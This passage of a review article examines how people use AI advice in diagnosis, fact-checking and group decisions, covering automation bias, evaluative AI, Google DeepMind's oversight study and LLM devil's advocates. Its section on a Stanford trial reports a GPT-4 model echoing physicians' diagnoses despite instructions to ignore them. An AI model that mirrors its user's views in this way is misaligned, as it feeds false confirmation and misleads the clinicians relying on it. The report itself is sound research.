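The original first reader or the AI flagged 124 cancers that the original screening had missed, and the pairs recalled 31 of those women, or 25%. They also accepted 26% of the AI's false alarms. So on cancers that the original screening had missed, the pairs were no more likely to accept a correct warning than a false one. When the original screening had found the cancer, they recalled 93% of the women whom the first reader or the AI had flagged.

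The comparison is somewhat unfair to the readers, because the AI sometimes correctly flagged a woman's mammogram but marked the wrong place on it. In 36 of the 84 overruled cancers with a known location, the AI marked only the wrong areas. In another 20, it marked the cancer but also areas without cancer. Warren and colleagues suggest reducing false marks, having the AI consider earlier mammograms, and showing its confidence in each mark.

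### When the AI repeats the doctor's mistake

An alert that appears only when the AI disagrees cannot reveal an error that the AI shares with its user, because the user sees no alert whether both are right or both are wrong. In the London study, neither the first reader nor the AI flagged 92 of the 136 cancers found between screenings. Some of these may have been invisible at the time, but such an alert would not have appeared for any of them.

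PRAIM's normal labels may make radiologists more likely to miss cancers that the AI also missed. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with a normal label, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the comparison group, they found 25 among 107,164 examinations that the AI had rated normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. Radiologists using the AI spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled normal, compared with 30 seconds on examinations with neither a label nor an alert. These figures are consistent with the label making radiologists look less carefully, but the numbers of cancers are small, and radiologists' choices about when to use the software could also explain the difference.

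*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) examines "false confirmation", in which a wrong AI reinforces a person's wrong judgment. It cites an earlier study by Rosenbacke in which doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of the doctors changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI agreed with it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors.

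In the researchers' own experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. This is a routine task, and a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains fewer tumour cells than the pathologist estimated. The experts first worked alone, then two weeks later estimated the same images again with predictions from a real AI model. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made large errors on some of the others.

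In cases where the first and final estimates were both wrong, the researchers calculated how much weight the final estimate gave to the first one and to the AI's.

| | AI close to the first estimate and wrong in the same direction | AI more than 15 points from the first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

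Experts gave the AI more weight when it repeated their mistake, and they were more confident in the result. The difference in weights is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers filtered only the first column. They left out cases where the final estimate was no longer wrong in the same direction, which excluded experts who corrected themselves. The study also had no group that repeated the task without the AI, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between two attempts.

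The higher confidence is justified only if the AI's errors are largely independent of the expert's, and an expert cannot tell that from a single image. The hospital could find out by having another person recheck a random sample of the cases where the expert and the AI agree.

The experts judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown. Rosbach and colleagues expected this to strengthen confirmation bias, but it seemed to weaken it. Under time pressure, the experts moved an average of 55% of the way towards the AI's estimate, compared with 49% without it, and how close the AI was to their first estimate mattered somewhat less. The researchers suggest that rushed people follow the AI whether or not it agrees with them, so automation bias replaces confirmation bias. The rise in reliance on the AI was statistically significant, but they did not test whether the apparent drop in confirmation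 bias was larger than chance. The time pressure on pathologists at work also comes from the number of slides they have to read, not from a countdown for each one.

### Committing to a judgment before seeing advice

The safety net warns radiologists only after they have made a first judgment. Steps that make people think for themselves like this are called cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues tested several of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that they reduced over-reliance on the AI more than showing explanations of its recommendations did. People tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

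*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford, compared showing physicians an AI's analysis before and after they gave their own. Seventy US physicians worked through written cases based on real patients, using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Some saw the model's analysis first. Others wrote down their diagnoses and next steps, then pasted them into the system with the case. The model then produced its own analysis and a table showing where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with the evidence for and against each diagnosis. Physicians could question the model before submitting a final answer.

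Physicians scored 75% without the AI, 82% when they answered before seeing its answer, and 85% when they saw its answer first. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. Committing to an answer first therefore did not make these physicians more accurate, perhaps because the model was better than they were, averaging 87% by itself, so being swayed by it usually helped.

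Among physicians who answered before consulting the AI, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose after the consultation in 52 cases and fell in 12. All but one of the falls were by a single point. Like raw counts of changed answers, these figures partly reflect how often the AI was right.

The order also affected the model. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases and found that the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when the model went first, and in 48% when it had already read the physician's answer, despite instructions to ignore it. Some of the agreements in the model's table therefore repeated the physician's own opinion, which makes false confirmation more likely. A designer could avoid this by having the model analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer, then compare the two. Vara's system similarly scores mammograms without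 using the radiologist's opinion.

Newer results do not settle which order is best. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that clinicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of difficult kidney cases with AI advice, versus 37.2% without it. They rarely abandoned a correct first answer after seeing the advice. But GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, so they left much of its correct advice unused. By contrast, *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies that found better results when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

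*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured how people respond when an AI contradicts their first judgment. It combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, finding growths during colonoscopies and spotting deepfakes. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent but rejected most of the good advice.

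The researchers compared this with asking a second person to break the tie without seeing the AI's answer. They calculated the results of that approach from answers people had given unaided. On average, the AI disagrees and is right in about 21 of 100 cases, and disagrees and is wrong in about 13. The last column of the table below is calculated from these averages.

| Who settles the disagreement | Sides with the AI when it is right | Sides with the AI when it is wrong | Right answers (of 34) |
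|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the advice | 34% | 20% | 17.5 |
| A second person, without seeing it | 71% | 53% | 21 |
| Nobody: the AI's answer always stands | 100% | 100% | 21 |

The second person improved accuracy in all ten datasets, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. Most of the gain came from siding with the AI more often, since the AI was right in most disagreements. Always following the AI would have been as accurate on average, although the second person improved on the AI in some datasets. The method needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases and, like the safety net, accepts every answer the first person and the AI agree on.

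In the two British studies, the people who settled disagreements could see the AI's marks. A reader who worked without the marks would be less likely to dismiss a cancer just because the AI had also marked harmless areas. But that reader would get no help finding the cancers that most radiologists miss.

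## Showing evidence without a verdict

Drug alerts, AI Consult and mammogram software all give their users a conclusion. An advisor could instead present the evidence it has found and let users draw their own conclusions, so they would have no answer to accept or reject.

The computer scientist Tim Miller calls this approach evaluative AI. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he imagines two friends with equally good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why, as most AI advisors do. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest, but never gives you an answer. At one of Miller's talks, more than 100 people had to choose between the two, and only three preferred Bluster.

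### The case against recommendations

Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one hypothesis. The explanation that comes with it usually makes this worse, because it contains only the evidence for the recommended answer and against the others. A doctor who favours a different diagnosis can learn why the system rejected it, but not what supports it.

A recommendation also gives the user a second problem. The doctor already has to explain the patient's symptoms, and now has to work out whether the AI's reasoning is sound. Miller cites research finding that experts use intuition to narrow a decision to a few likely options, then examine these one at a time. Good experts look for evidence for and against each option. An advisor could support this process by providing evidence about whichever option the expert is considering.

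Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. It is not meant for a doctor who has a few seconds to answer a pop-up. The advisor may still narrow the options, for example by listing the two most likely diseases without choosing between them.

People may not read the evidence. Miller reports that people often ignore explanations, and he and his colleagues saw expert board-game players do this when using an AI assistant. He thinks evidence will hold people's attention better, because it concerns their own hypothesis and there is no recommendation to fall back on. But using evidence also takes more work, which people don't have to do when they choose between two imaginary friends at a talk. *To Trust or to Think* found that people tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, and *What Does Explainable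 AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier.

Some evaluative AI systems measure evidence with a quantity called weight of evidence, which is the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule on a logarithmic scale:

weight = log₂ [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

A fact has a weight of +1 if it is twice as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, and a weight of −2 if it is a quarter as likely. If the two facts are independent given the hypothesis, their weights add up to −1, which halves the odds that the hypothesis is true. The tool in *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) uses this method to show evidence for and against different diagnoses of skin cancer.

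*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reported an early test in which people made more accurate decisions with evidence for and against each hypothesis than with recommendations or with explanations alone. They also relied on the AI less, though under-reliance was slightly higher than with recommendations.

### An experiment on estimating incomes

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, got a less favourable result. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four real people earned more than the median income. Participants saw 20 characteristics of each person, including age, education and whether they worked part-time. They received a fixed £3 plus a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates.

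The AI was a simple statistical model that correctly classified 15 of the 20 people in the experiment's pool. Its evidence was bar charts and short texts showing how strongly each characteristic raised or lowered the model's estimate. Kornowicz randomly assigned participants to five groups. Those in the evaluative AI group had to click one button to see the evidence for a high income and another for the evidence against it.

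| Group | People | Average Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only, always visible | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI (evidence on request) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The model alone scored 0.178 (lower is better), and someone who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25. The evaluative AI group did worst on average, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.154). All three groups with access to evidence took significantly longer than the other two, but their estimates were not measurably better.

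In the evaluative AI group, 57 of the 91 participants (63%) opened the evidence on both sides in every round. When participants later described how they had reached their estimates, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 characteristics, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative AI group. Kornowicz suggests that people let the AI do some of their thinking, which the design is supposed to prevent. However, about half of the evaluative AI group mentioned the AI, and some may have done so instead of listing the characteristics it had pointed out.

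Unlike in Kornowicz's experiment, participants in the study by Le and colleagues estimated house prices from only six features and could always see some evidence. Kornowicz's participants also had less to gain from the AI, since 44% of those working alone did better than the model. They were laypeople making four quick estimates, so the experiment is weak evidence about experts making important decisions.

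### When users can guess the verdict

The house-price experiment by Tian and colleagues also tested Miller's design. One group of 97 people saw evidence for and against a low, medium and high price for each house, but not the model's prediction. This group and the group that received ordinary recommendations were both more accurate than people without AI. Neither group had a significant advantage over people without AI when the researchers weighted the three price bands equally, which suggests that the AI helped mainly with the most common band.

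Hiding the prediction hardly changed how often people adopted it. When people's first judgment differed from the model's prediction, they switched to the prediction 41% of the time if they could see it and 39% if they could not. Users can often guess the prediction by looking for the price band with the most evidence in its favour.

Tian and colleagues' own system also hides the prediction, but it questions the user's argument. The user predicts a price band, selects the features that support it and states their confidence. The model then calculates how confident it would be in the user's answer if it knew only those features, and how much one more feature would change this:

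Δ = P(user's answer | user's features and the new one) − P(user's answer | user's features)

The system can bring up any feature that changes the model's confidence by more than four percentage points. Suppose a user predicts a high price because the house is large, but the model's confidence in that answer falls from 70% to 50% when it takes the poor kitchen into account. The system first asks how the kitchen affects the user's own confidence. It then shows the model's estimate and how often similar houses in its data sold for a high price. It also asks about features that weaken the user's argument and presents the strongest case for a different price band.

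People who used this system followed 54% of the model's wrong predictions, compared with 67% for people who received recommendations. But they also rejected 28% of its correct predictions, compared with 20%. The model was right about eight of every ten houses, so for every ten houses, people using this system followed about 0.25 fewer wrong predictions and rejected about 0.63 more correct ones. Reducing over-reliance this way is worthwhile only if following a wrong prediction is much more harmful than rejecting a correct one.

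Over-reliance fell only in some groups, such as people who knew more about the housing market and those with a university degree. Of 102 users who compared the system with an ordinary recommendation, 75 said they would have preferred the recommendation. Some found the questions confusing, and others said the system made them doubt their answers.

A recommendation can also change which mistakes people make without changing how many they make. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a particular theme. The AI was right 70% of the time. The researchers separated people's ability to recognise a theme (d′) from the amount of evidence they needed before reporting one (c):

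d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that a person detects, F is the share of absent themes that they report by mistake, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations. Suppose one person detects 69% of real themes and wrongly reports 7% of absent ones, while another detects 93% and wrongly reports 31%. If half the sets contain the theme, both are right 81% of the time. Both also have a d′ of about 2, but c is +0.5 for the first person and −0.5 for the second, because the second needs much less evidence to report a theme.

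Accuracy was similar in all five groups, but the three groups that received recommendations needed less evidence to report a theme. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence as people with no AI, and were the slowest, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 seconds for people who received only a recommendation.

Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias. It could also be an improvement, since people without AI were very reluctant to report a theme and the best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

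### Ranking the hypotheses

In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose a way to combine the evidence for and against each hypothesis. They represent evidence and hypotheses as points in a network whose links show which points support or attack others. Each point and link has a weight between 0 and 1. A formula raises or lowers the strength of each point according to the points that support or attack it, and the system ranks the hypotheses by strength.

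In the paper's medical example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, and diagnoses support or attack treatments. A matrix that links each item of evidence directly to each hypothesis cannot represent these intermediate steps. Antiviral drugs and antibiotics both have a final strength of 0.40, and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, has 0.31. A doctor who distrusts a test result can reduce its weight and see whether the ranking changes.

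Yin and colleagues also list properties that a ranking should have. For example, more supporting evidence should never lower a hypothesis's rank, and adding equally strong evidence on both sides should leave the ranking unchanged. Several existing formulas meet these conditions, but it is unclear whether they prevent small changes in the evidence from reversing the ranking. The strengths are not probabilities and depend on the starting weights. In the example, every point starts at 0.5, so a positive laboratory test counts for no more than a cough. Yin and colleagues have not tested the idea with users, who might treat the top-ranked hypothesis as a recommendation.

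A simpler alternative is to present two rival answers and argue for both. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza) describes a study of this design, in which clinicians choose between two diagnoses, each with a persuasive justification. The study will measure whether clinicians choose correctly and whether they feel the decision is their own.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

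The best evidence for withholding the verdict comes from a study of fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) looked for ways people could supervise AI systems more accurate than themselves. They asked raters recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Google's chatbot Gemini were accurate. They scored the answers against the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers on each of 1,918 sentences.

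The researchers also trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, to check the sentences. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotes, explained what they implied about each claim and gave an overall verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. The most common verdict became its final verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed. For example, if 20 of 33 usable attempts rated a sentence accurate, the final verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

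The AI judged 87.7% of all the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working alone, but it judged only 60.5% correctly among the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. The researchers tested ways to help raters with these difficult sentences, using ten groups with an average of 72 raters each. One group had no help, and the others saw different combinations of search results, quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The table gives the accuracy of four groups. The 45% figure is calculated from the other figures.

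| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposing AI analyses | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

Only the group that saw search results and quotes was significantly more accurate overall than the unaided group. A figure caption in the paper gives the unaided raters' accuracy as 69.3%, but 67.3% fits the other results.

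Raters could choose other answers, such as "unsupported" or "disputed", but the researchers counted these as "inaccurate", so the figures also show roughly how far raters moved towards the AI's verdict. Shown reasoning and verdicts, they moved about 15 percentage points towards the verdict when it was right and about 16 when it was wrong, so the full analysis persuaded them but didn't help them tell correct verdicts from incorrect ones. Shown only search results and quotes, they moved 8 points towards the hidden verdict when it was right and slightly away from it when it was wrong.

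Quotes may be harmless partly because they can be accurate even when the AI's verdict is wrong. The AI sometimes finds the right web page but draws the wrong conclusion from it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they classified each case by the final verdict without checking whether the evidence was misleading, so the study doesn't show that raters can resist bad evidence.

The other groups' results suggest the quotes were important. Search results alone made no significant difference, although that group spent the most time on each sentence. A verdict alone helped when it was right and did no statistically significant harm when it was wrong. When the verdict came with a confidence score, raters clearly relied on it too much, even though they knew the AI could be mistaken.

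The two opposing analyses, one for the sentence's accuracy and one against it, were a simple form of debate without replies. Raters may have ignored them because together they were twice as long as any other form of help. The researchers also had not trained the model to argue for both sides, so the result is weak evidence about debates in which each side can answer the other.

Jain and colleagues present the success of the quotes as support for Miller's evaluative AI, but their system did not sort the quotes into evidence for and against each answer. The opposing analyses did make a case for each answer, but they also included verdicts, and they did not help. The study supports showing people the sources more than it supports arguing both sides.

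The best form of help also depends on how often the AI is right. If raters' accuracy in each column of the table stayed the same, they would do better with reasoning and verdicts than with quotes alone once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. On these 280 sentences it was right only 60.5% of the time, so the harm from its wrong verdicts offset much of the benefit.

### Giving people the cases where the AI is unsure

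The researchers then combined the raters' answers with the AI's. They accepted the AI's verdict on the 1,638 sentences where its confidence was above 62%, and used the raters' majority verdict on the other 280. The gain over using the AI alone is

gain = share of cases given to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases)

The majority verdict of unaided raters was right on 71.3% of these sentences, which raised total accuracy by 14.6% × (71.3% − 60.5%), or about 1.6 percentage points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. In a later round, raters saw search results and quotes. Their majority verdict was right 84.5% of the time, and total accuracy rose to 91.3%, higher than the AI or the raters achieved alone.

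This method works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and people do better than the AI where it is unsure. It cannot correct confident mistakes, because nobody reviews them. The AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the sentences it kept, so even perfect raters could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they measured the result on, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

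### What changed with practice

The 91.3% figure may overstate the benefit of showing evidence. The researchers opened that round to everyone who had taken part before, in order to collect enough ratings for a majority vote. The 89.3% figure came from an earlier round, so practice may explain part of the difference.

Further experiments support this explanation. By then, unaided raters judged 74.1% of the difficult sentences correctly, up from 67.3%. Search results and quotes no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw the full analysis with verdicts and confidence did significantly worse than unaided raters, at 70.0%. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with the raters' majority votes gave 90.3% accuracy when they had no help, 90.5% when they saw quotes and 88.9% when they saw the full analysis.

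Following the AI could reduce the experienced raters' accuracy more, because the gap between their accuracy and the AI's had grown. They may also have become better at finding evidence themselves, which would make the AI's quotes less useful. An organisation that tests an advisor on new staff could therefore keep using a design that makes those staff less accurate as they gain experience.

Motivation may have a similar effect. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Those who saw quotes were right 72.4% of the time and those without help 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The bonus did not stop raters from over-relying on the AI when they saw its reasoning and verdicts.

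### Why the results differ

The DeepMind study found a benefit from showing evidence, at least for inexperienced raters, but Kornowicz did not. His participants probably didn't ignore the evidence, since 63% of his evaluative AI group opened all of it. Similarly, in *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking study with 208 participants, 64% opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three people never opened a document. Participants in that study rated the evidence as useful more often than anything else they saw, and some said that comparing it with the AI's explanation helped them spot errors.

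*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports further results from the same study. Participants used the AI's prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. They could see the AI's predictions, so withholding the verdict may be unnecessary if people have useful evidence to check it against.

A better explanation is that "evidence" means different things in the two studies. Kornowicz's participants already had all 20 facts about each person, and the AI added only the weight it gave each one. If the AI gave a fact too much weight, participants had no independent way to find out. The DeepMind raters received quotes from web pages that they would otherwise have had to find themselves. A quote can settle a factual question even for someone who knows nothing about how the AI works.

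The choice of cases also favoured the DeepMind design. Its raters saw only sentences on which the AI was unsure and less accurate than people, so a persuasive verdict was especially likely to do harm. Kornowicz's participants saw cases regardless of the AI's confidence, and the group shown only a recommendation had the best average score.

The difference between the studies may also be smaller than it looks. The DeepMind researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help, and the overall gain from quotes had a p-value of 0.023. If none of the nine had any effect, there would be roughly a one in five chance of at least one result this strong. Kornowicz's experiment could have missed a small benefit. A more direct test would use the income task and give one group a new fact about each person, such as their occupation, while showing another group only the AI's weighting of the facts already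 provided.

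## AI devil's advocates in group and individual decisions

An AI advisor can argue against whatever the user currently believes. Groups have long given this job to people. According to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the Catholic Church began using a devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. The Church dropped the traditional post in 1983, but later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens to argue against making Mother Teresa a saint. Hitchens was one of her fiercest critics, so he believed the case he was making, which an assigned devil's advocate may not.

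### Assigned and sincere dissent

The same article describes an experiment that the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her students began in 1998. Participants, all of whom favoured low compensation for a personal-injury claim, discussed it by computer in what seemed to be groups of four. The researchers had scripted the other members' messages. Some participants met no disagreement. Others read one set of arguments for high compensation, attributed either to a member who believed them or to one whom the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate.

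Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who faced sincere dissent produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original position, as if convincing themselves that they had been right.

Perhaps people discounted the advocate because they did not know what the advocate really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this with a management problem. An accomplice typed the same script in every group. In the three devil's advocate conditions, participants either did not know the advocate's own opinion, knew it was the opposite of the script, or knew it matched the script. All participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent led to more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the devil's advocate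 conditions, which did not differ from one another.

Neither experiment measured whether people reached a correct answer. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment on whether groups looked mainly for information that supported their favourite option. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues put 201 employees and managers into groups of three whose members either all preferred the same option or disagreed, and had some groups use a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent a biased search, partly through its effect on the group's confidence. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) conclude from a review of their own research that devil's advocacy reduces this bias, but less than genuine dissent does.

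An appointed devil's advocate may still be better than none. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 research summary that found people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Roberto (2012) describes an experiment in which groups with a devil's advocate did much better at solving a murder mystery than groups without one. Those advocates were told to question assumptions and encourage different thinking, whereas Nemeth's advocates argued for a fixed position. Questions may be more useful when group members hold different clues.

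### How much an assigned objection is worth

Suppose a group is 80% sure that its plan is good, and one colleague sincerely objects to half of all bad plans and a tenth of good ones. If this colleague objects, the odds that the plan is good fall from 4 to 0.8, so the group should be 44% sure. If the colleague doesn't object, the group should be 88% sure. An appointed devil's advocate objects to every plan, so the likelihood ratio is 1. People are right to ignore the mere fact that the advocate disagrees, and the group should stay at 80%.

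The content of a devil's advocate's objection can still be evidence about the plan. Suppose a group is 80% confident that its plan is good, and the advocate can find a strong objection to 70% of bad plans but only 20% of good ones. A strong objection should lower the group's confidence to 53%. A weak one should raise it to 91%, because the advocate looked for a serious problem and did not find one. But this works only if the group can tell strong objections from weak ones. If a fluent language model can make its objections look strong for 90% of bad plans and 80% of good ones, a strong-looking objection should lower the group's confidence only to 78%.

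This arithmetic does not fully explain Nemeth's results. When participants knew that the devil's advocate believed the script, the advocate's opinion was as informative as a sincere dissenter's, but the advocate still did not help. Spirituality & Health suggests that people respond differently to someone who is playing a role, partly because they cannot hope to change that person's mind. The article also argues that sincere dissent makes people think more broadly even when the dissenter is wrong, which would mean that an objection can be valuable without containing any good evidence.

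### A devil's advocate for groups that use AI

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, hoped that a language model could offer "genuine opposing viewpoints" without making any group member feel threatened. But the model's instructions specified which side to attack, so its opposition was no more genuine than a human devil's advocate's.

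The experiment included 350 people in 120 groups of two or three. They predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, first alone and then after seeing a prediction from an AI called RiskComp and discussing the case. The majority's final prediction counted as the group's decision. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few previous offences out of RiskComp's training data. On the cases in the experiment, RiskComp's predictions were correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others, or about 56% overall.

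Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo played that role and opposed either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's first predictions. A static version posted three short criticisms at the start of the discussion. An interactive version replied whenever someone argued for the side it opposed.

Only the interactive advocate that opposed RiskComp significantly improved accuracy over groups with no advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269), probably seven percentage points at most. This is weak evidence, because with four versions of the advocate tested, there was roughly a one in six chance of at least one result this strong even if none worked. Chiang and colleagues describe the gain as more appropriate reliance on AI, but they defined appropriate reliance by accuracy, so it is not a separate finding. None of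 the advocates significantly changed how often groups followed RiskComp when it was right or when it was wrong.

The gain came mainly from cases involving defendants similar to those in RiskComp's training data. The advocate did not reliably help with the Black defendants for whom RiskComp was most often wrong, perhaps because the language model had RiskComp's prediction but no information about the gap in RiskComp's training data.

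People in the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest, at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for those with the static advocate that opposed RiskComp. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than people without an advocate did (3.8 compared with 4.4). Their discussions were about 200 words longer, so the advocate may have helped by making them deliberate more. Some participants ignored the advocate when it repeated itself.

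The AI devil's advocate had little effect when it argued against the majority. Chiang and colleagues suggest that its arguments were not convincing enough or that they lowered people's confidence and willingness to talk. Current models are much more capable than GPT-3.5-turbo, which the study used, and may argue better.

### A facilitator that did not know the answer

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5, and a task with a correct answer. Groups of three had to choose the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings. Each member saw only some of the ratings, which favoured a different candidate for each member, so they had to share what they had seen.

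GPT-5 followed the discussion and could summarise it, encourage quiet members to speak, or argue for another candidate if the group was agreeing too quickly. It sent these messages either to the whole group or privately to each member. It had no access to the ratings, so its only information about the candidates was what members mentioned.

All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without help (33%). This rose to 26 of 46 (57%) with private messages and was the same with shared ones. The facilitator can only have helped by changing how people discussed and used their own information. Groups with shared messages, for example, revealed an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without help. But the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the objections, because the same groups also received summaries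 and encouragement.

The facilitator also made unanimous votes much more likely. A group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, so part of the gain may have come from winning over the last dissenter in groups that otherwise favored the right candidate. Some other groups may have become unanimous about the wrong candidate.

Participants preferred the shared facilitator to the private one on seven of eight measures, including satisfaction and the feeling of collaborating with it, although it was no more accurate.

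### Speaking up for a junior colleague

A devil's advocate could also help someone who is afraid to disagree. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied 96 people in South Korea in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The researchers gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe option and the junior reasons to prefer a risky one, and told juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluations.

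Every group made one decision without AI and one with GPT-4o, which posted a gentle counterargument after every eight messages. In half the groups, the junior member could also send objections privately to GPT-4o, which reworded them and posted them as its own.

When the AI wrote all the counterarguments itself, juniors' satisfaction with the decision rose by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. When it also passed on juniors' objections, their satisfaction fell by about 0.6 points, and they felt less safe expressing disagreement. Only 12 juniors tried each version. The study could not measure accuracy because neither option was objectively correct. Final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time, so the AI's own counterarguments did not clearly give juniors more influence.

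Passing on the junior's views anonymously made sincere dissent look assigned. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The seniors could not tell that a colleague really disagreed, and that fact was the most informative part of the objection.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) hypothesizes that moderate opposition could improve both decisions and satisfaction, while too much could overload the group and discourage people from using the tool.

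### Arguing with designers and students

In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students to improve a website for reporting problems such as potholes. After a first draft, 15 students simply reflected on their work, 15 followed a written guide to possible conflicts between the people affected, and 15 received two rounds of objections from an AI agent. Han and Martelaro adapted the guide from the agent's instructions.

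| Average per student | Reflection | Written guide | AI opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Reconsidered what makes a design effective (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Changed their design thinking (1 to 7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

Students reported reconsidering as much with the guide as with the AI opponent, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how many ideas they edited or added. The AI raised some concerns that neither of the other groups thought of. But the researchers measured edits and students' opinions of their own work, which do not show whether the designs improved.

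*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) measured performance in an experiment where 85 students and recent graduates used different chatbots to learn a concept and solve a logic puzzle. A chatbot that offered counterarguments did not produce significantly higher scores than an ordinary one after correction for multiple comparisons, but a chatbot that gave hints instead of full answers improved puzzle scores. People using the counterargument chatbot reported high mental demand but little frustration, and answered only about a third of its quizzes on opposing views. Users of the ordinary chatbot felt they understood the concept well but had the lowest average score.

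Shorter criticisms attached to an AI's output may also encourage scrutiny. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026) cites earlier work in which these "provocations" made people reflect more on tasks like drawing up shortlists. More reflection does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

### Better arguments or second thoughts?

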